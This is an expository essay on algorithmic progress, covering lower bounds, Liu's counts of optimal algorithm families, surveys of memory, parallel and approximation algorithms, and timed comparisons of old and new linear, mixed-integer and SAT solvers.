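Decades without progress can mean that nobody has found a better algorithm or that none exists. A lower bound, which is a proof that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain number of steps, can show which is true. If the best known algorithm matches that bound up to a constant factor, its family's time complexity cannot improve further.

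A simple proof limits how much comparison sorting can improve. There are n! possible orders for n items, and the algorithm has to work out which one it was given. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ orders. Three items have six possible orders, but two comparisons can distinguish only four, so some inputs need a third. In general, k must be at least log₂(n!), which grows like n log n. For a million items the minimum is about 18.5 million comparisons, and merge sort needs at most about 20 million, so no future comparison sort can save more than a few per cent.

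The proof covers only algorithms that sort by comparing items, so it does not apply to the separate family for whole numbers in a small range. It may be possible to get around any lower bound by changing the problem or the operations allowed.

For matrix chain multiplication, a matching lower bound came about a decade after Hu and Shing's n log n algorithm. Liu reports that Prakash Ramanan proved it in 1991, first for a related problem about dividing polygons into triangles, and that Phillip Bradford and colleagues gave a more direct proof in 1995. The lower bound, rather than neglect, therefore explains why the family has not improved since Hu and Shing.

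Edit distance, the fewest edits that turn one string into another, took much longer. Turning "stone" into "store" takes one edit. For longer strings, the usual method fills in a grid where each cell holds the edit distance between the first i letters of one string and the first j letters of the other, calculated from three neighbouring cells. Two strings of n letters need n² cells, or a trillion for strings of a million letters. By 1978 the best lower bound was n log n, which left room for a gain of about 50,000-fold at that length.

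In 2015 two teams closed nearly all of this gap with proofs that assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which is unproven. SETH concerns the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with v variables, each either true or false, can be made true. Trying every combination of values takes about 2ᵛ steps. SETH is roughly the conjecture that no method does substantially better on all such formulas.

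SETH bears on edit distance because a logical formula can be translated into an edit distance problem. One can divide the formula's v variables into two halves and encode the 2^(v/2) combinations of each half in a long string, so that computing the edit distance between the two strings determines whether the formula can be true. The strings have a length of about 2^(v/2), so a quadratic algorithm takes about 2ᵛ steps, which is no better than trying every combination. An n^1.9 algorithm would take about 2^(0.95v) steps and would refute SETH. So if SETH is true, the exponent for edit distance cannot fall below 2. The argument still permits savings by a factor such as log n, and William Masek and Michael Paterson had already found one by 1980.

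One family of algorithms had no large gains from 1968 to 2015. It probably never had room for them, though it appeared to have plenty throughout that period.

### How many families can still improve

Liu looked for lower bounds for all 113 families and compared them with the best algorithms. The table gives her counts.

| Best known algorithm | Best lower bound | Families | Gain still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
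| Slower than polynomial | Slower than polynomial | 22 | No move to polynomial time, in most cases only if P ≠ NP |
| Slower than polynomial | Polynomial | 4 | Perhaps exponential |
| Polynomial | In the same class | 50 | Little or none |
| Polynomial | In a lower class | 32 | Polynomial |
| Faster than linear | Faster than linear | 5 | Small |

Liu calls 64% of the families optimal, which matches the total for the 50 polynomial families and the 22 very hard ones (72 of 113). Of the 50 polynomial families, 32 run in linear time, 12 in n log n and 6 in n². *Algorithm Improvement*, a keynote talk on the same data, says nearly two-thirds are optimal and describes this as both a triumph for the field and a challenge for future progress.

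A further 15% have a gap that grows more slowly than n, and Liu considers them close to optimal. That label is generous, because it would include a gap of √n, which is a factor of a thousand at a million items. Matrix multiplication would also qualify. Its only listed lower bound is the time needed to read the matrices, and the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm takes about n^1.19 steps for matrices with n entries, so the possible gain at a million entries is about 13-fold.

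If Liu's classification holds, it is nearly impossible for the same families to repeat their past rate of transformative improvement. About 15 of them had an enormous gain, but only 4 could still go from exponential to polynomial time, so the future share is at most 3.5%. The four probably include factoring whole numbers and deciding whether two networks have the same structure, because the best known methods for both take more than polynomial time and Liu lists no lower bound for either beyond the time needed to read the input. Her exponential class also includes running times between polynomial and exponential, so for some of the four, a move to polynomial time might be a smaller gain than "exponential" suggests.

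The number of families with room for smaller gains is probably an overestimate as well. For more than half the families, Liu's list has only a trivial lower bound, usually the time it takes to read the input. For maximum subarray, that bound is enough to rule out asymptotic improvement, because Kadane's algorithm already runs in linear time. Where the best known algorithm is slower than the bound, the gap may exist only because nobody has proved a higher bound, as with edit distance before 2015.

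### What optimality depends on

The 22 very hard families count as optimal mostly because of an unproven conjecture, that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. In Liu's list, 17 of the 22 are NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) or belong to a related class of hard counting problems. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these 17 would prove that P = NP.

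The other five do not have this label. One is the problem of converting one kind of simple pattern-matching machine into another, where the output can be exponentially larger than the input. No algorithm can write an exponentially long answer in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP.

The same research group has cited Liu's work for two different optimal shares, and the 17 conditional cases may explain the difference. Rome and colleagues gave the share as 64% in December 2025, while Li and colleagues gave it as "around half" in May 2026. The later paper cites both the thesis and a 2023 working paper by Liu, Sherry and others, *How Close are Algorithms to being Optimal?* Removing the 17 families from the 72 leaves 55, which lowers the share to 49%. The group may now count only families whose optimality does not depend on P ≠ NP, though revised data could also explain the change. Until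 the newer data are public, a range from about half to 64% is safer than either number.

Even if P ≠ NP, NP-hard problems may have more room for improvement than Liu's table suggests. Liu writes that an NP-hard problem has an exponential lower bound if and only if P ≠ NP, but the conjecture rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. An algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps is slower than any polynomial-time algorithm but much faster than one that takes 2ⁿ steps. At n = 100 it needs about 2 × 10¹³ steps, or five hours at a billion steps per second, while 2ⁿ steps take 40 trillion years. That improvement would be transformative for anyone who needed to solve the travelling salesman problem for 100 cities, and it would be consistent with P ≠ NP. Ruling it out requires a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most researchers in the area also assume in their work.

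A proof that P = NP would also differ from an ordinary advance in one family, because if any NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, all of them can. Most of the 17 families would therefore leap together or not at all, so the probability of any leap is close to the probability for a single family. If each family had a 1% chance, treating them as independent would put the probability of at least one leap at 16% instead of close to 1%.

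Liu's list also has entries that do not quite match the standard problem. One is maximum flow, the problem of finding how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. She gives it a quadratic lower bound that depends on SETH. In 2022, however, Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and colleagues found an algorithm for whole-number capacities that takes only slightly more than linear time. Their result does not contradict SETH, because the hardness proof concerns more demanding versions of the problem, such as calculating many flows in one network. Someone who had concluded from the list in 2021 that the family had no room for large gains would have missed one of the decade's best-known algorithmic advances.

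### Why progress slowed

In their draft, Sherry and Thompson offered two possible reasons for the decline since the 1970s. Researchers may have found the easy improvements first, leaving ones that are smaller or harder to find, or they may have shifted their attention to approximate algorithms. The published article added a third reason, that many families had already reached their optimum. Liu tested this third reason and concluded that her data support it.

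Her counts allow a rough estimate of how much of the decline it explains. If 7% of 113 families improved in the 2010s, that is about 8. Seventy-two families were optimal at the end of the period, which leaves 41 with possible room. Some of the 8 may have become optimal during the decade, so between 41 and 49 had room at its start, and 16–20% of those improved. Including the 22 very hard families among those with room lowers the rate to 11–13%. They can be included because going from 2ⁿ to 1.9ⁿ steps is still an improvement in time complexity.

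If we exclude families that were already optimal, the rate falls from 33% to between 11% and 20%, instead of to 7%. The 33% figure for the 1970s needs the same correction, because some families were already optimal then, such as comparison sorting, which had merge sort. That correction would raise the 33% and widen the gap again. Optimality is probably the largest cause of the fall, but something else also reduced the rate.

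Diminishing returns could account for the rest, but the evidence does not clearly distinguish them from the possibility that some algorithms are already optimal and nobody has proved it. If half of the 41 families with apparent room are really where edit distance was before 2015, then the rate among families that could improve was about twice as high, and there is little left to explain. Newer lower bounds could show which explanation is right. Research on lower bounds grew sharply in the 1970s, when 23% of families gained a better bound, compared with 5% in the 1960s. But every bound in Liu's data from after the 2000s depends on a conjecture, which suggests that unconditional proofs have become very hard to find.

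The case for a shift to approximation is weaker. In Li and colleagues' data, approximate algorithms improved about 8–12% of problems in each decade since the 1970s, with no surge to match the collapse in improvements from exact algorithms. Only 28 of their 118 problems have any relevant approximate algorithm, so for most families researchers had no such alternative, though they could still have moved to different problems. Sherry and Thompson also point out that the causation may run the other way, and people may have turned to approximation because exact methods had stopped improving.

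A fourth possibility is that the families in the sample got older. If most improvements come soon after a family's first algorithm, a decade with 23 new families will show more improvements than a decade with few, even if researchers work the same way in both. Relying on textbooks adds to this effect, because a problem posed in 2012 may take many years to reach a textbook, and the survey would miss it and its early gains. The 7% is therefore a reasonable rate for long-established textbook problems, but it is probably too low for the problems researchers worked on most actively in the 2010s.

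## Surveys of memory, parallel and approximate algorithms

All the rates so far are for improvements in the number of steps an algorithm takes to reach an exact answer. Someone with a large dataset may care more about whether the job fits in memory or can be split across a thousand processors, and may accept a slightly wrong answer. Thompson's group at MIT has since reassessed largely the same textbook problems on each of these measures, and large gains are much more common on some measures than on others.

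### Memory

Rome and colleagues measured auxiliary memory, the working storage that an algorithm needs on top of its input and output. Finding the largest number in a list requires storing only one number, however long the list is, while merge sort usually needs a second list as long as the first. Only 14% of the papers that introduced the algorithms analysed their memory use, and later papers covered another 9%. *The Space Race* (Rome, 2023), an earlier thesis on the same data, reports that the team itself derived 638 of the more than 800 figures.

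Nearly 80% of the 118 families have had no reduction in memory use since their first algorithm, apart from constant factors, while just under half have had little or no improvement in running time. The main reason for the difference is probably that memory use had less room to fall. In 84% of families, the most memory-efficient algorithm uses memory that grows no faster than n, but only 39% have an algorithm whose running time grows that slowly. Brute-force methods are slow but need little memory, because they can try one candidate at a time and keep only the best. Replacing them with faster algorithms, which produced much of the 14% figure for running time, may therefore save no memory.

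A faster algorithm can need more memory than a slower one. Brute force for the travelling salesman problem stores only the current route and the shortest one found so far, while the Held–Karp algorithm stores about n × 2ⁿ route lengths for n cities. Held–Karp can solve the problem for up to 30 cities in a trillion steps, but storing the lengths for 30 cities at eight bytes each would take about 258 gigabytes. A computer with 32 gigabytes of memory could handle at most 27 cities.

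In 17% of families, the fastest algorithm is not the one that needs the least memory, so users have to choose between speed and memory. This share has grown by 1.79 percentage points per decade. It includes trade-offs of any size, and some hardly matter. For example, maximum subarray had a trade-off from 1978, when Shamos published his method of halving the list, until 1982, when Kadane's one-pass method removed it. Shamos's method has to keep track of about log n unfinished halves, but for a million numbers that is only about 20 items, and the method takes 50,000 times fewer steps than the one before it.

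The data may also miss some trade-offs. Rome and colleagues list the travelling salesman problem among 19 families for which their database has no algorithm with linear memory or less, although brute force can solve it with linear memory. Trade-offs seem to be rarer among data structures, which are ways of storing data for repeated use. In a 2024 thesis, *On Algorithmic Progress in Data Structures and Approximation Algorithms*, Li found that only 4 of 28 types of data structure had ever had a trade-off between storage and the speed of different operations, and that 2 still do.

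Every family that improved did so faster than the access speed of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, which has risen by about 3% a year since 2000. Most also outpaced DRAM's capacity, which has risen by 24% a year. But Rome and colleagues describe measuring each family's rate from its first algorithm to its current best one, which leaves out any later years without improvement. A 1,000-fold saving made within ten years then counts as 100% a year, even if no improvement followed for 40 years. Averaged over all 50 years, the rate would be 15%, less than the growth in capacity. The comparison with access speed is safer, since 3% a year compounds to only about 4-fold in 50 years. However, an algorithm that uses less memory does not always access it less often, because it can read the same item many times.

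### Parallel algorithms

A parallel algorithm divides a job among processors that run at the same time. Its *work* is the total number of steps on all processors, and its *span* is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. To add up a million numbers, 1,000 processors can each add 1,000 of them and then combine the partial sums in pairs, which takes ten more rounds. This takes 1,009 steps instead of the 999,999 needed by one processor, a 991-fold speed-up. With 500,000 processors, it takes 20 steps. Adding more processors would not help, because the span is 20. The work is 999,999 additions in every case.

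*Progress in Parallel Algorithms* (Tontici, 2024) collects parallel algorithms for problems on the group's list. Since the 1980s, more of these problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones, though most parallel algorithms do not improve on the complexity of earlier ones. Exceeding the sequential count is a low bar, because only 7% of families had a sequential improvement in the 2010s. Li and colleagues, summarising Tontici's thesis, report that over half the problems have at least one parallel algorithm. Typical speed-ups are 10-fold or 100-fold on a personal computer and about a million-fold on a supercomputer.

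The number of processors limits these gains, so almost no family could count as transformed on this measure. A million-fold gain over 50 years only matches the hardware baseline. For an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps, a million processors raise the largest solvable n by about 20. The user also has to buy or rent the processors, so part of the gain comes from hardware. The finding that over half the problems have a parallel algorithm therefore shows how widely parallel computing applies, but is weak evidence of how much each family gained.

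### Approximation

An approximation algorithm returns an answer with a known limit on its error. The limit can be a fixed amount or, as is usual for the travelling salesman problem, a ratio. If the shortest tour is 1,000 km, an algorithm with a ratio of 1.5 never returns a tour longer than 1,500 km.

Nicos Christofides published an algorithm with this ratio in 1976. It works when a direct trip between two cities is never longer than a detour through a third, and the guarantee follows from its steps:

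1. Link all the cities with the shortest possible network. Removing one leg from the best tour leaves a path that links every city, so the network is no longer than the best tour.
2. Find the cities with an odd number of links and join them in pairs as cheaply as possible. A tour of only these cities, in the order in which the best tour visits them, is no longer than the best tour. Taking every other leg of it gives two possible pairings, and the shorter one is at most half as long as the best tour.
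3. Every city now has an even number of links, so a traveller can use each link once and return to the start. Skipping cities already visited never makes the trip longer.

The total is at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 times the best tour, and the method takes about n³ steps. By contrast, Li and colleagues report that finding the exact solution for 85,900 cities took 136 years of processor time, even with analysis specific to that instance.

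Errors of a fixed amount are common in other families, such as all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of junctions in a network. When all links have the same length, a 1999 algorithm finds routes at most two links longer than the shortest. It takes about V^2.5 × √(log V) steps for V junctions, while the usual exact methods take V³. For a million junctions, that is about 220 times fewer steps.

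Li and colleagues collected 332 approximation algorithms for the 118 problems and compared them with the best exact ones. Approximation has significantly improved the time complexity of about a fifth of the problems. Between a quarter and a third of the intractable problems, which take more than polynomial time to solve exactly, have a polynomial-time approximation. Including approximation algorithms also raises the share of problems with a linear-time algorithm from 35% to 43%, or by about ten problems.

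Li and colleagues also converted the speed-ups to yearly rates, as Sherry and Thompson had done. On this measure, 85–90% of problems show no noticeable speed-up for any combination of input size and permitted error. That seems to conflict with the finding that one-fifth of problems improved, which would leave only 80% with no gain. The difference may come from small gains spread over many years, since a 10-fold gain over 60 years is only 3.9% a year. Exact algorithms have also caught up with some earlier approximations.

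Only one problem, set cover, moves to a faster class when the permitted error rises beyond a constant. The task in set cover is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every item. A quadratic-time method exists, but for a million items it may choose up to about 14 times as many sets as necessary.

Constant factors are a more serious weakness here than in the survey of exact algorithms. Three-quarters of the problems with approximation algorithms have one whose error the user can make as small as desired by allowing more steps. One possible running time is n^(1+1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. For ε = 0.5 that is n³, and for ε = 0.1 it is n¹¹, which is also polynomial but means 10³³ steps for a thousand items. In other schemes, greater accuracy increases the constant factor, which Li and colleagues leave out. They cite Sherry and Thompson's finding that constants rarely matter,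 but that check covered only exact algorithms. Li and colleagues also mention that the linear-time approximation for travelling salesman problems on a map has large constants.

### How many problems have an approximation algorithm

The paper gives two figures for the share of problems that have approximation algorithms. It reports 40% in its results section, which would be about 47 of the 118 problems. In its methods section, it excludes 60 problems that have none, either because nobody has defined a suitable measure of error or because few researchers were interested. It also excludes 30 whose only approximation algorithms were irrelevant, for example because nobody had analysed their running time or error. That leaves 28 problems, or 24%.

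The 28 are clearly the problems with at least one relevant, analysed algorithm. The 40% seems to be a looser count of problems with any approximation algorithm, but it does not match the 58 problems (49%) left after the first step. It may come from an earlier or partly filtered version of the data. The choice of count affects estimates of how often approximation helps when it is available. If about 24 problems gained, that is 86% of the 28 but about half of the 47 problems that the 40% implies.

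It also affects the estimate of enormous gains. Li found immense yearly rates of improvement in about a sixth of the problems with both exact and approximate algorithms, which would be 5 of the 28 or 8 of the 47. Liu counted 26 families that still take more than polynomial time. If a quarter to a third of them have a polynomial-time approximation, 7 to 9 families would have an enormous gain. All these estimates put the share of the 118 problems with an enormous gain from approximation at roughly 4–8%.

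Li and colleagues measure these gains against the best exact method, so the gains add to those from exact algorithms. Exact algorithms transformed about 15 families, and adding these 5 to 9 gives 20 to 24, or 17–20% of the list. If the textbook list is the right reference class at all, a forecaster whose users can accept some error should start somewhat above 14%.

### The same pattern on one list of problems

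The table compares the results. Its exact running-time figures come from Sherry and Thompson, and the share for enormous gains from approximation is the estimate given above.

| Measure | Sample | Little or no gain | Large gains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact running time | 113 families, 110 with rates | Just under half | 14% above 1,000% a year | Worst case only; often starts from brute force |
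| Memory (Rome and colleagues) | 118 families, over 800 algorithms | Nearly 80% | About 20% improved, most faster than DRAM capacity | The team derived most of the figures |
| Parallel running time (Tontici) | Problems from the same list | Under half have no parallel algorithm | Up to about a million-fold | Depends on processor count; work does not fall |
| Approximate running time (Li and colleagues) | 118 problems, 332 algorithms | 85–90% | Roughly 4–8% | Leaves out constants and methods without proven error limits |

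The rows for exact running time and memory measure improvement over a family's first algorithm, which may be very poor, while the approximation row measures improvement over the best exact algorithm now available. A problem that already has a linear-time exact algorithm therefore has almost nothing to gain from approximation. So the 85–90% figure does not show that research on approximation has been less successful than research on exact algorithms.

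Except for parallel algorithms, the results are similar, with many families gaining almost nothing and a few gaining a huge amount. Li and colleagues remark that very few of the gains from approximation are moderate. This pattern arises partly because constant factors are left out, so moderate scores can come only from small changes in the exponent or from factors such as log n. A measure that included constants would probably show more families with moderate gains.

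The four surveys confirm one another less strongly than independent samples would. Algorithm Wiki lists them all as research that its database supported, and Thompson was an author or supervisor of each. They share one list of textbook problems, which is biased towards famous ones, and Li and colleagues took about 80 of their approximation algorithms from the database. If the list is unrepresentative, all four results are affected. Rome proposed checking it against other measures of importance, such as a problem's popularity on Wikipedia or how often it occurs in open-source libraries. Using those measures to choose a new sample would be a better test than measuring something else about the same problems.

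### From approximation algorithms to neural networks

Li and colleagues suggest that the approximations neural networks learn could be less robust than the algorithms they replace. A network of a given size performs a fixed number of calculations for each output, or a multiple of that number if it reasons in several steps. The Time Hierarchy Theorem, a result from 1965, shows that some problems take more time than any such fixed limit allows, so networks must approximate the answers. But Li and colleagues found that few textbook problems have approximation algorithms with guarantees, so many functions that networks learn will probably lack guarantees too.

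The first part of this argument applies to a network that computes the answer itself. A network that writes and runs a sorting program can return an exactly sorted list of any length the computer can handle. The second part relies on a survey that left out methods whose error nobody had analysed. The survey can show that proven guarantees are rare, but not how well methods without them perform.

For the travelling salesman problem, they perform very well. The 2-Opt method starts with any tour and replaces two of its legs with two others whenever that makes the tour shorter, until no such exchange helps. *The Approximation Ratio of the 2-Opt Heuristic* (2019) proves that, under the same condition on detours as for Christofides's method, the result for n cities can be up to √(n/2) times as long as the best tour. For a million cities that is a factor of 707. The method can also be extremely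 slow. In *Worst Case and Probabilistic Analysis of the 2-Opt Algorithm for the TSP* (2023), Englert, Röglin and Vöcking constructed maps of 1,600 cities on which it can make about 2 × 10³¹ improvements before stopping.

On realistic maps, however, 2-Opt usually finishes after far fewer than n² improvements, with a tour within a few per cent of the shortest. The Lin–Kernighan method extends the same idea and is one of the best in practice. Yet *On the Approximation Ratio of the k-Opt and Lin-Kernighan Algorithm* (2019) gives it the same upper bound on error as 2-Opt. Someone choosing by guarantees alone would prefer Christofides's method to either.

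Worst-case running times can mislead in the same way. Dantzig's simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on examples that Victor Klee and George Minty constructed in 1972. The ellipsoid method was the first to take polynomial time on every input, but Roughgarden (2020) notes in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* that it cannot compete with simplex in practice. A switch from simplex to the ellipsoid method would therefore look like a transformative improvement in a survey of worst cases, even though users would have lost speed. Interior-point methods, which came five years after the ellipsoid method, were both polynomial and competitive. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) says that simplex is still an essential part of all linear-programming software, and offers a new proof that a version of it takes polynomial time on average under assumptions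 based on how the software works.

Training a neural network means finding settings that minimise its errors, which depend on those settings in complicated ways. Roughgarden recalls that researchers used to dismiss such problems as intractable, but simple methods often solve them well.

How well an algorithm typically performs depends on which inputs it usually gets. 2-Opt works well on ordinary maps, but an opponent who chose the map could make it fail. It is often harder to describe which inputs learned methods handle well, so Li and colleagues' concern about robustness is reasonable where inputs may be unusual or chosen to cause failure. That does not mean learned approximations will usually be inaccurate.

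Some learned methods can also have guarantees. In *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023) designed neural networks for a large class of problems that includes maximum cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They proved that networks of polynomial size can represent the best polynomial-time approximation algorithms for this class, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which is unproven. Training may not find those algorithms, but Yau and colleagues also use the trained network to calculate a limit on how good any solution could be. If the network finds a cut of 95 links and the limit is 100, the user knows that this cut is within about 5% of the best, though the network may do worse on the next input.

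## Old and new solvers compared on the same benchmarks

Simplex and 2-Opt do much better on ordinary inputs than their guarantees suggest, so surveys of worst cases can miss progress that users notice. Researchers measure that progress by timing old and new programs on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test problems. The programs are usually solvers, which combine many algorithms to handle one broad type of problem. Running times in seconds include the constant factors that the surveys leave out, but they also depend on the computer.

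### Separating software from hardware

The most direct method is to run the old and new solvers on the same computer. This assumes that the computer suits both equally well. A modern machine puts an old program at a disadvantage, because the program cannot use newer processor instructions or more memory than it was designed to use. It may not run at all. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that 20 years was close to the longest gap they could test this way, because their old programs failed to run on one of their newer systems.

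A researcher who can also find old hardware can run old and new solvers on both old and new machines. This shows how much each solver gains from a faster machine, provided the solvers and machines are typical of their time.

Even if the old programs are lost, records of their performance may survive. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, took such records and subtracted an estimate of what faster hardware had contributed. This works only if we know how much faster hardware helps, and if it helps old and new programs equally.

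All these methods depend on the choice of test problems. A comparison may fail because new solvers finish old problems too quickly to time or because old solvers never finish new ones. Developers also tune their solvers to well-known benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is on other problems. But people tend to formulate their problems in ways that current solvers can handle, so collections contain few problems that only a future solver could manage.

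### Linear programming and the 43-million-fold claim

A linear program might be used to work out how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most profit, given its limited materials and machine time. In 2010, US presidential science advisers argued that algorithms had improved more than processors, citing an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. One such production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. The advisers attributed a factor of 1,000 to processors and the remaining factor of 43,000 to algorithms.

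Slides by Gurobi (2017), a solver company, seem to describe the same model, which has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. All the runs used one 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 processor. The 1988 version of the solver CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. The gain from algorithms, about 43,500-fold, was therefore measured on fixed hardware. The 82-year figure was probably calculated, since 29.8 days times 1,000 is 81.6 years. A computer from 1988 would almost certainly have lacked the memory for the model. According to Koch and colleagues, the largest linear program a 1999 test machine could handle had about 1.7 million variables.

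Grötschel's model is weak evidence for a general claim because it is only one model, and it improved unusually fast. The best-known study of average gains is Bixby (2002), by a developer of CPLEX. As Koch and colleagues report, it covers 1987 to 2001 and attributes a speed-up of about 1,000-fold to algorithms and another 1,000-fold to machines. For 1997 to 2001, the average gain over 677 problems was only 2.3-fold, though it was over 20-fold for models with more than 500,000 constraints. Grötschel's model gained 91-fold between 1997 and 2003, and Grace thinks somebody very likely chose it to show a large speed-up.

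Progress in linear programming then slowed sharply. Koch and colleagues ran solvers from about 2001 and 2020 on the same modern computer, using the fastest solver from each period for each problem. On 56 linear programs, the new solvers were about nine times faster on average, an improvement of 12% a year. Algorithms had earlier improved 1,000-fold in 14 years, or 64% a year. According to Gurobi's slides, practitioners consider linear programming a solved problem, though some large models are still difficult.

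To estimate the hardware effect, Koch and colleagues also ran unchanged code on a Pentium III and on their modern machine, which was about 20 times faster. This agrees well with the increase of about 23-fold from compounding the SPECInt growth rates for the same years. But their slides show that the advantage fell to about 9-fold when the modern machine's other cores were busy.

### Mixed-integer programming

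In a mixed-integer program, some of the variables must be whole numbers. A company cannot build 2.5 warehouses, for example. This makes the problem NP-hard. Solvers mainly use a method called branch and bound:

1. Solve the problem as an ordinary linear program, ignoring the whole-number rule. Suppose the answer is 2.5 warehouses.
2. Split the problem into two branches, one allowing at most two warehouses and the other at least three, and repeat the first step for each.
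3. Drop any branch whose linear program already gives a worse result than the best whole-number solution found so far.

Each linear program is a node in a tree, and the tree can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Solvers keep it small partly by adding cutting planes, constraints that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones.

Koch and colleagues found that better algorithms made solvers about 50 times faster on average between 2001 and 2020, or 22% faster each year, on the 105 problems that old and new solvers could both finish within a day. Together with faster hardware, the gain was about 1,000-fold. The gain varied widely between problems. One took 54 seconds with an old solver on an old machine and 1.62 seconds with a new solver on a new machine, which is hardly more than the hardware alone would give. Another fell from 32 hours to 2.67 seconds, a 43,725-fold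 gain.

The average of 50 leaves out the problems that only new solvers can finish. Of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, 149 were too hard for any old solver to finish within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers finished those in 104 seconds on average. Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken, so any average that includes these problems depends on an arbitrary assumption about that time. The table gives the speed-ups that Koch and colleagues calculated for the whole benchmark under different rules.

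| Time assigned to an unsolved problem | Limit of 1 hour | Limit of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit | 37-fold | 335-fold |
| 10 times the limit | 226-fold | 1,647-fold |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374-fold | 8,125-fold |

The same solvers on the same problems therefore improved by anything from 37-fold to 8,125-fold. Koch and colleagues recommend reporting the 50-fold speed-up and the 62% of newly solvable problems separately. Even the 50-fold figure is biased, because it excludes problems that the new solvers could not finish within six hours, and progress on some of those may have been slight. Five problems from the 2003 version of the benchmark were still unsolved.

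### How an average reaches 780,000-fold

Some published gains for mixed-integer programming are far larger. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a cumulative 780,000-fold gain from software between 1991 and 2015. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that, on 1,892 problems with the hardware held fixed, solvers doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years, which compounds to about 680,000-fold.

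Direct comparisons show much smaller gains than the presidential advisers cited. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX on 1,734 problems and found an average gain of 67.9-fold. The advisers cited a gain of about 30,000-fold for almost the same period, 1991 to 2008.

Time limits explain part of the difference. Lodi stopped each run after 30,000 seconds. By then, the 1991 version had solved only 15% of a slightly larger set of problems, and the 2007 version had solved 67%. The old version would have needed much longer for the rest, so 67.9 underestimates the speedup. But measuring an average speedup of 780,000 directly would require running the old solver for about nine days on each problem that the new one solves in a second.

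Such factors can come from multiplying the gains between successive versions. Suppose a test has two problems and a limit of 1,000 seconds, and a failure counts as 1,000 seconds. Version 1 solves the first problem in 100 seconds, and versions 2 and 3 both solve it in 10. Only version 3 solves the second problem, in 100 seconds. If each comparison leaves out problems that neither version solves and problems that both solve easily, version 2 is 10 times faster than version 1 on the first problem, and version 3 is 10 times faster than version 2 on the second. Multiplying these gains gives 100-fold, but comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives 10-fold on each problem. A chain of a dozen versions could exaggerate the average gain far more, though it would also include gains on problems that the first version could never have solved.

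*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* multiplies 780,000 by a hardware gain of 570,000 to get 450 billion. Compounding the SPECInt rates over the same period, 1993 to 2015, gives a hardware gain of only about 540-fold. A gain of 570,000 is plausible only for machines with ever more processors, and solvers cannot use many processors efficiently.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speedup since the early 2000s at between 1,000-fold and a million-fold, but that includes gains from faster hardware. Gurobi advertises a 91-fold speedup since version 1.1 of its solver, from 2009. If that figure covers the years up to 2026, it averages about 30% a year, above the 22% that Koch and colleagues found, although Gurobi chose the test problems. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that several newer solvers from Chinese companies,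 including COPT, now rank among the best on public benchmarks, so following one company's product may miss some of the progress.

As far as Koch and colleagues knew, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs) in 2020, but developers now increasingly use them for linear programs. Old solvers cannot run on a GPU, so timing old and new solvers on the same machine will separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress less cleanly than before.

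### Large gains with no better worst case

Sherry and Thompson's survey would count all this progress as zero, because mixed-integer programming still takes exponential time in the worst case. Solvers can still get faster on real problems, because those problems usually have some structure that a solver can exploit.

If a problem has 60 yes-or-no variables, the tree can have up to 2⁶⁰ final branches. A step that works out the values of 20 variables in advance reduces the maximum to 2⁴⁰, about a million times fewer. On a problem where the step finds nothing, the maximum is still 2⁶⁰, so the step greatly helps people with problems like the first one without improving the worst case.

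Koch and colleagues' data show this happening. The problem with the 43,725-fold speedup took the old solver 28,354 nodes and the new one a single node. Of the 339 problems, the old solvers finished two at the first node and the new ones finished 25. Clever techniques matter more here than extra computing power. With a day per problem instead of two hours, the old solvers finished only 14 more.

Theory can also take a long time to reach users. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart by Bixby in which one version of a commercial solver was almost ten times faster than the previous one, a jump labeled "Mining Theoretical Backlog". The faster version introduced cutting planes, including some that Ralph Gomory had invented in the 1950s. A survey that dates progress by publication would place this advance decades before users benefited from it.

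Koch and colleagues see signs of diminishing returns, because each new idea helps a smaller share of problems. They also say that a better algorithm typically makes a problem solvable first, then algorithms and hardware both make solving it faster, and once the problem is easy, nearly all further gains come from hardware. A benchmark of old problems will therefore understate current progress in algorithms.

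### Satisfiability on machines from 1999 and 2019

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 Xeon machine with solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 Pentium III. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many they solved.

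| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Average of three new solvers | 94 | 191 |
| Problems solved by any of the old ones | 87 | 124 |
| Problems solved by any of the new ones | 124 | 198 |

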